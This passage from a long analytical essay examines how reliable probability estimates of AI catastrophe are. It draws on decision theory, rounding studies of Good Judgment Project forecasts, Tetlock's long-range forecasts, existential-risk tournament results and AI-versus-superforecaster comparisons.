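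That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart, a difference of at least a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the forecasters' written reasons were the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI system might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. They also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show whose guess to trust.

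Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials use these figures. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then treat as vague fears again. An official who took the numbers literally might do more harm, because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths seems to justify stopping AI development.

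The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives more reasons why the guesses could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania can rule out ten thousand and ten billion, but a small probability has no such natural limits. Even good data may not help. Researchers have fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and extending it to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorism causes human extinction within fifty years. But that extends the curve about seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight downward bend would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller.

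People can also choose a middling probability because it seems modest. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, he says 5%, because 1% would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. titotal concludes that estimates of extinction risk are more likely to confuse than to inform, but the example supports a narrower point, that knowing little about an event does not justify giving it a probability of about 5%. titotal is also extremely confident, without any dataset, that Vladimir Putin will not die next year by slipping on a banana peel, so a rough probability can be informative without a study behind it.

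### Doubt in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. One reader asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but asked why a policy should not also have to do well if the risk is high.

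An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people who avoid numbers are still making estimates. "Negligible" is an estimate too, and readers will disagree about what it means. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts one such misunderstanding. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but their report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the phrase thought people would read it as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement and authorised the invasion.

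Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. The Metaculus employee imagined a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, and she gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because the possibility of the attack alone contributes 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. The mistake was presumably an accident, but nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only that the attack was unlikely and would make her more worried.

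Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, but a forecast of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do. If everyone expected engineers to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but that would be a bad reason to abandon the deflection programme. Similarly, two people who both forecast 5% for AI may be assuming very different efforts to prevent catastrophe.

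Harford adds that even an accurate forecast may be about the wrong quantity. He retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They gave little thought to whether that power would come from mainframes, laptops or games consoles, which was what their company needed to know. A total probability of catastrophe has the same defect, because it does not show which danger to guard against. A chain estimate is more useful because a reader can see which step contributes most to the total and whether a policy would affect that step.

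### Two people who both say 5%

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard costing 2 units would rule it out. Anna is sure the true risk is 5%. Ben thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, so his probability of catastrophe is the mean, also 5%.

Without the safeguard, each expects to lose 5% × 100 = 5, so both should pay 2 for it. Ben's range is wide, with a top end 99 times the bottom, but this doesn't affect the choice because only the mean matters for a single event, as in the game with two coins. Howard (1988) reaches the same rule in *Uncertainty about Probability*, using nuclear power plants as his example.

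Narayanan and Kapoor are uneasy about the mean because scoring rules, the formulas used to grade forecasts, reward a forecaster for reporting the mean of the values she thinks possible, whereas her "true belief" might be closer to the median. Suppose she is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, and otherwise thinks it is 49.1%. Her median is 0.1% and her mean is 5%. If she went by the median, she would decline the safeguard, saving 2 but accepting an expected loss of 5. She should therefore use the mean to decide whether to buy it, even if the median describes her outlook better.

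Suppose that Anna and Ben can learn the true risk before they decide. Anna gains nothing, because she already knows it. Ben would skip the safeguard if the risk were 0.1%, for an expected loss of 0.1, and would buy it for 2 if the risk were 9.9%. On average he would lose 1.05 instead of 2. The difference of 0.95 is the value of information, which is how much learning a fact before deciding improves the outcome on average. Ben should therefore be willing to pay almost half the price of the safeguard to learn the true risk.

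| | Anna: firm 5% | Ben: 0.1% or 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of buying it at once | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost if the true risk is known first | 2 | 1.05 |
| Value of learning the true risk | 0 | 0.95 |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 exposures | 64% | 45% |

Real studies are less reliable than this, and their value falls quickly as their error rate rises. Suppose a study gives Ben the right answer 80% of the time. If it reports a low risk, there is still a 20% chance that the risk is 9.9%, so his credence is 20% × 9.9% + 80% × 0.1% = 2.06%. That is just high enough to make the safeguard worth buying, so he would buy it whatever the study found, and the study is worth nothing to him. A study that is right 90% of the time would lower his credence to 1.08% if it reported a low risk, and is worth 0.46.

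Waiting also carries a risk, because if Ben goes unprotected until a perfectly reliable study is done, he bears whatever part of the danger falls in that period. Waiting is worthwhile for him only if that part is less than about a fifth of the total. Anna is always worse off waiting. A risk estimate of 5% therefore can't justify waiting for more research by itself, because the decision also depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how much of the danger will arrive before the research does.

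The last row of the table shows what happens if Anna and Ben face the same danger 20 times without protection. For Anna, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64%, as in the earlier example of twenty developers. Ben has to average the chances for his two possibilities. The chance is 2% if the risk is 0.1% each time and 88% if it is 9.9%, so his average is 45%. Both expect one catastrophe on average, but Ben's figure is the average of almost none and about two. If the catastrophe is extinction, only the first one counts, so survival is more likely on Ben's estimate than on Anna's.

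Experience also affects them differently. Howard showed that when one nuclear plant in a group fails, the probability one must assign to a second failing can rise greatly. If Ben sees one catastrophe, he becomes 99% sure that the risk is 9.9%, and his credence in another next time nearly doubles, to 9.8%. If he instead gets through ten exposures safely, his credence in a catastrophe next time falls to 2.7%. Anna's credence stays at 5% in both cases.

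Whether the range matters also depends on the price of the safeguard. Ben would decline it at either of his two values if it cost 12, and buy it at either if it cost 0.05, so learning the true risk would be worth nothing to him at those prices. More research is useful to him only if the range includes both risks at which he would buy the safeguard and risks at which he would not.

### What "confidence" can mean

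Anna would say she is confident in her 5% and Ben would say he isn't, but confidence can mean different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) distinguish three in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. The reliability of the available evidence is how much an estimate depends on knowledge of the case rather than on the analyst's starting assumptions. The range of reasonable opinion is how much reasonable people could disagree about the estimate. Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and money available for it.

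An estimate can do well on one of these and badly on another. Climate scientists base their projections on detailed simulations, but different models give substantially different results, so reasonable opinion covers a wide range even though the evidence is good. The evidence on the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is thin and opinions vary, but a few more months of study would hardly change anyone's view.

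Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the difference with decisions by two presidents. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But he could find no other part of the programme, so he offered the judgement with low confidence. Bush decided that he could not justify a pre-emptive strike on that basis. He could also afford to wait, because the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb. (Israel destroyed it later that year.)

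In the autumn of 2010, intelligence officials told Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. Obama asked for more intelligence. By the following spring, the evidence was still inconclusive and his advisers still disagreed. But they had run out of ways to learn more, and the people in the compound might leave at any time, so Obama ordered the raid. George W. Bush had stronger evidence about al-Kibar but decided against a strike.

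To see whether officials notice these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 students at the National War College, most of them American military officers and civilian security officials, three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. They randomly varied the probability that the intelligence was correct (for instance, that the hostages were in the suspected compound) and each of the three kinds of confidence, and all four affected the answers. The officials most favored delay when analysts said that further study could change the estimate. When analysts said that it would not, support for delay averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale if the analysts disagreed among themselves and 4.3 if they didn't. Friedman and Zeckhauser find this sensible, but by the arithmetic of Ben's case it looks like a mistake, since waiting has a downside and the officials would learn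 nothing from it. Some may have hoped, though, that the analysts would come to agree in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and judge that forecasts of AI catastrophe do poorly on evidence and on range of opinion. They leave out responsiveness, which matters most to the choice between acting now and waiting. The signs of responsiveness are mixed. Eight weeks of argument barely changed the sceptics' estimates in Rosenberg's project, yet Carlsmith doubled his estimate in a year, and the LEAP experts' figure for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Argument seems to change these estimates little, though events could change them a lot. If so, a government would learn more from tests that detect dangerous abilities early than from another round of debate.

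### Saying how far the number might move

Readers could not tell from Hubinger's "more than 10%" how firmly he held it. People often deal with this problem by being vague, saying "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely". Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving the exact best guess with a statement of its resilience. One of his examples is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year, with the warning that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by 6 percentage points. Another gives the same 12% with a range of 0% to 45% for what a group of superforecasters would say.

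In this form, Anna would say "5%, and I don't expect to change my mind", and Ben would say "5%, but the right study would move me almost 5 points up or down". Ben can't say which way he will move. If he expected to end up higher on average, he should already have raised his estimate.

A probability can be resilient even when its range is wide. Suppose Ben could not learn from any study in time whether the risk is 0.1% or 9.9%. His range is as wide as before, but his 5% is now as resilient as Anna's, and he has no reason to delay. A forecaster who says how resilient her probability is should therefore name the evidence she has in mind, such as a week's reading, next year's safety tests or the arrival of a much more capable system.

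Lewis objects to rounding because it discards information and the error carries forward into later calculations. Rounding 12% to 10%, for example, makes every result that depends on it a sixth too low. Rounding Carlsmith's six probabilities to the nearest 10% gives an overall probability between 4.1% and 6.3%, depending on whether those ending in five are rounded up or down, compared with 5.1% unrounded. That difference hardly matters next to a range of 0.1% to 40%. Rounding distorts small numbers far more, since someone who works in whole percentages has to turn 0.1% into either zero or 1%.

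### An experiment with rounding

If subjective probabilities were as vague as their critics think, rounding them should not make them less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 participants answered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

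The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and graded it again. They tried three sets of categories: the seven verbal categories that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, three for low, medium and high confidence, and two for phrases such as "we judge that", which convey only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much the score worsened on average.

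| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

Rounding made even untrained people's forecasts worse, so their finer distinctions carried some information. The superforecasters' percentage losses are huge partly because their original scores were close to zero. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that does not happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest third, raises the score about seventyfold, to 0.028. Medians are less sensitive to such cases, and by that measure the superforecasters still lost 55% with three categories.

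An hour of training in probability made people's fine distinctions more reliable, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. The researchers could confirm that superforecasters, on average, distinguished about 11 categories of probability. Lewis warns against reading this as a limit. A superforecaster who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still be right slightly more often than not, and a test of this size could miss that.

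The tournament is weak evidence that 5% describes AI risk better than "unlikely" does. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and anyone who stayed in the tournament saw many outcomes and could learn from them. The researchers also rounded the numbers afterwards instead of asking a separate group to forecast in words.

The results for unlikely events are less clear than the overall figures. When the researchers replaced every forecast below about 14% with 7%, the superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average. Scores for the participants as a whole became 3.4% worse on average but improved by 0.5% on the median question. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters apparently gave very low probabilities too often. Jeffrey Friedman, the study's first author, told the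 U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, and the superforecasters' results support this. But the comparison shows only that their forecasts of 1% or 2% were better than 7%, not that anyone can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, which is the gap between many forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### Who has to justify what?

The complaint about justification is the hardest to answer with arithmetic. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that in standard decision theory the reliability of the evidence makes no difference to the best choice, as with Anna and Ben. They still think reliability matters in politics, because many people believe that governments should not cause harm without concrete grounds. A court will not convict a defendant just because people like him are usually guilty, even if that makes his guilt highly probable.

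But a low estimate is no easier to justify. Suppose a government allows a company to release a dangerous system because it puts the chance of catastrophe at only one in 10,000. The government has no better reference class or theory for that figure than for 5%, and the people exposed to the danger can reasonably reject it.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection in a footnote. They say the burden of proof is on high estimates because campaigners are using them to argue for limits on freedom. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people used them to argue for restrictions. This makes permission the default, which is how most countries treat publishing and most software. By contrast, a drug manufacturer has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The dispute is therefore about whether releasing an advanced AI system is more like publishing a book or selling a drug,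 and the width of the range does not settle that.

Narayanan and Kapoor's test for policies also depends on a probability more than it seems to. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.05 and has no benefit except preventing the catastrophe. It is worth buying even at the lowest risk Ben considers possible. But it would be a waste if the risk were negligible, so it fails their test. Someone certain that AI posed no danger would also reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that their test is about what a government may impose on people, not what anyone should believe. Even so, a government that followed the test would act as though it had settled on a probability close to zero.

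Their demand that forecasters explain their method and evidence, and that governments ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' numbers, is easier to defend. Carlsmith's chain meets this standard better than Hubinger's bare 10%, because a citizen who objects to the total can dispute the step she rejects. The same standard applies to Thorstad's estimate of one in five million.

To justify buying the safeguard that costs 2, officials also only have to show that the risk is above 2%, not that it is 5%. For the one that costs 0.05, they have to show that the risk is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A ban on AI development that cost 40 on the same scale would be justified only if the risk were above 40%, and very few of the forecasters in these surveys would support an estimate that high.

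## How accurate have forecasters been on long-range and AI questions?

Nobody can yet grade an estimate of AI catastrophe, but some of the people who gave one have also forecast events whose outcomes are now known. Researchers have graded forecasts about nuclear weapons, national borders, clean energy and AI, including a few made 25 years ahead.

### Grading a probability

The Brier score, which Friedman's team used in the rounding experiment, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

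The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 90% forecast scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11 if the event happens and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 if it doesn't. Lower is again better, but this score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite score.

The choice of score matters most for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. For this reason, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend the logarithmic score to anyone who wants forecasters to avoid missing a cataclysm.

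Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging at 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 events she gives a 20% chance will happen. Good calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. In a town where it rains one day in ten, one forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain every day. Another gives 50% on one day in five, and it rains on half of those days. She gives 0% on the rest, and it rains on none of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a Brier score of 0.05 and the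 first 0.09 (lower is better), because the second can partly tell wet days from dry ones. Statisticians call this ability resolution.

### World politics, from months to decades

In the late twentieth century, Tetlock asked specialists and educated outsiders to forecast political and economic events up to five years ahead. The specialists struggled to beat both people from other fields and a simple extrapolation of how often leaders, policies and economic indicators had changed. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the project never supported the popular exaggeration that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Accuracy did fall for events further in the future, at a rate that varied by region and subject.

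The intelligence agencies' tournament of 2011 to 2015 gave a more hopeful result. Its organisers called the most accurate 2% of participants in a given year "superforecasters". Murphy and colleagues cite research that found these people stayed accurate over several years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. The tournament showed that some people have a lasting skill at forecasting world politics, but most of its questions closed within months.

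Testing the same skill over decades is harder because few people wrote down forecasts that anyone can now grade. Open Philanthropy found that old forecasts are often too vague to mark as right or wrong, and that checking even a precise one may require figures that nobody still collects. Tetlock's long-range forecasts are an exception. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups for the probability of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 his team could score every answer.

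Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to judge whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a fair chance, and he left out easy cases such as whether Iceland would get nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Over 25 years, the answer turned out to be yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

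The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject. The table combines the forecasts for all three periods.

| | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% where nothing happened | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% where the event happened | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

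The experts were clearly better on nuclear weapons. At 10 and 25 years, they easily beat both a rule that always predicts no change and one that always gives the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups were well calibrated, and the experts' advantage came almost entirely from resolution, meaning they were better at telling which countries would build a bomb. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a companion paper, adds that a government would have done better to follow the nuclear experts whatever probability it chose as its threshold for acting.

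The experts had no advantage on borders, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with time. This may be because a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, while a sudden war can change a border.

Many forecasters also underestimated how risk accumulates. If an event has a 20% chance in each five-year period, its chance is 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25 years. People who started at 10% or more usually raised their estimate by less than this formula requires, and the nuclear experts came closest to it.

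The study has serious weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues list themselves. The samples were tiny, and people spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, writing zero if their probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all the answers were zeros. The results therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk over several decades.

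In 1997 Tetlock did ask one question about a catastrophe, the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the first ten years, the nuclear experts gave an average of 5% and the others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had, the experts would have scored worse despite their better record on proliferation, with an average logarithmic score of 3.21 against the others' 2.63 (lower is better). For the 50 years to 2047, the experts gave 29% and the others 30%.

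### The existential risk tournament, three years on

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the source of the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%, also included questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. These 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did.

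Superforecasters and domain experts (specialists answering questions in their own field) were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. Superforecasters and domain experts were both much more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

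But individual participants did not beat two rules that need no judgement: predicting that nothing will change, and predicting that the current trend will continue. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If the question is whether a country will use a nuclear weapon within two years and none does, a forecast of "no change" gets a perfect score. A forecaster who says 2% scores slightly worse, even if 2% was the right probability.

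Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to around the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

The participants did badly on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

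| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a logarithmic score of 3.8 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 2.5, where lower is better. The experts did better on all four outcomes, though the Olympiad result surprised them too. The four results are closer to one test than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general in 2022 would probably have missed all of them.

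Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. These results therefore don't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate or overestimate technological progress.

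The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### LEAP and the Riemann hypothesis

LEAP, the institute's expert panel, began only in 2025, so most of its forecasts are still open. One that already looks too low is about the length of software tasks that AI systems can handle. METR measures this by timing human experts on each task, then finding the longest tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

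On 8 May METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In 18 days the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by the end of December, and it had already passed the public's forecast. These forecasts underestimated AI progress, as did those of the biosecurity experts who expected AI to match virologists about five years later than it did.

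Another LEAP question shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on the question's exact wording. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

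The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) also records their reasons. Many of those with high estimates cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One expert with a lower estimate quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said of the problems in June, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious."

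On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the Lean proof-checking system, endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

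AI has therefore helped to solve a Millennium problem, but LEAP's question has not yet resolved as "yes". Murphy and colleagues' published terms require credible reports of a solution from the Clay Institute. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The Clay Institute has its own conditions for the prize, including publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 4 December, it responded to Alpöge's announcement in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute called the proof historic but said that computer verification is not enough and that mathematicians must also understand it.

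If the Forecasting Research Institute waits for those conditions to be met, the answer for 2027 will be no, because the two years from publication cannot end before late 2028. If it accepts an earlier statement that the problem is solved, the answer could be yes. The same proof could therefore give the median expert's 10% forecast a Brier score of 0.01 in the first case or 0.81 in the second.

Some forecasters had anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, said he had found the two-year rule and cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median for either experts or superforecasters, and 80% for 2040. The earlier forecasts therefore reflect beliefs about both what AI can do and how quickly a prize committee works.

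The figure for 2040 depends much less on the rule, so it is a better guide to what people expected of AI. If the yearly chance of a solution were constant, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply about 7% by the day of Alpöge's announcement, and 81% would imply about 12%. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have given those first fourteen months an even lower chance. This is another case, like the Olympiad medal and METR's measurements, of AI advancing faster than most forecasters thought likely, although events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen.

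### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of armed conflicts. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and more often require judgement about one-off events.

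In July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had matched superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

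"Matched" here means the institute could not detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%.

Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions that the AI systems answered. The institute acknowledged that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

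Another objection is that forecasters answering ForecastBench's market questions see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. A program that copied the price would have done about as well as both, so equal scores on these questions are weak evidence of equal judgement.

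Results from the forecasting site Metaculus are also less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares professional forecasters with AI over four quarters, from July 2024 to June 2025. Its figures show the professionals ahead in every quarter, although in one the lead could have been chance. The professionals also remained ahead of individual AI systems on the site's later leaderboard.

### The questions that come due

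A forecast can be scored only if its question can be resolved, and most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. ForecastBench ranks a new system provisionally after about ten days and adds it to the main table after 50 days. The graded questions in the existential risk tournament took up to three years to resolve, and the other 134, including those about extinction, are still open. Only Tetlock's small study includes forecasts as long as 25 years, and it covers two subjects.

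Some important forecasts will never be scored. LEAP asked its panel to rate the impact that AI will have had by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Murphy and colleagues decided in advance not to grade the answers because the question is subjective, so they can only track how opinions change. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The superforecasters had expected less impact from AI, and their average rose about twice as much.

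The graded questions about AI are also relevant to only part of Carlsmith's chain. Test scores, Olympiad medals and mathematical proofs are evidence about his first step, whether systems with such abilities can exist. The superforecasters who reviewed his report already thought that step was more likely than he did. Their overall probability was lower than his because of the last three steps, and none of the AI outcomes graded so far tests those.

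## Can a forecasting record show whose catastrophe estimate to trust?

A forecaster's record could still help with the later steps of Carlsmith's chain if it reflected a general skill. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu's *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* confirms that people who forecast world politics well tend to stay accurate. If the most accurate people also tended to give higher or lower estimates of AI catastrophe than others, their view would deserve extra weight.

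The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate participants therefore showed little tendency to give higher or lower risk estimates than the others.

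A result like this can mean there is no link, or that the test was too weak to find one. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one between about −0.15 and 0.15. But 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, the measured correlation would be only half the true one, and the plausible range would be −0.3 to 0.3. Even that range rules out a strong link, but not a modest one.

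The questions also came from a single three-year period, and different questions may have favoured different people. People who expect little to change did well on the many unlikely events that did not happen, and they probably give low estimates of catastrophe too. The AI questions favoured people who expected fast progress. If the two effects cancelled out, the correlation would be near zero even though each kind of question favoured one side.

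The experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters in the tournament, so it is not evidence that better forecasters side with the sceptics or with the worried, and the superforecasters' accuracy is no reason to favour their 0.38%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill relative to knowledge of AI. It also cites a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

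### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates rare risks?

A longer record would measure skill better, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no feasible record would be long enough. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. The first may be slightly better at everyday questions, and so have the better record, while still exaggerating rare risks by a factor of thousands.

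They support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of ending up with the better score.

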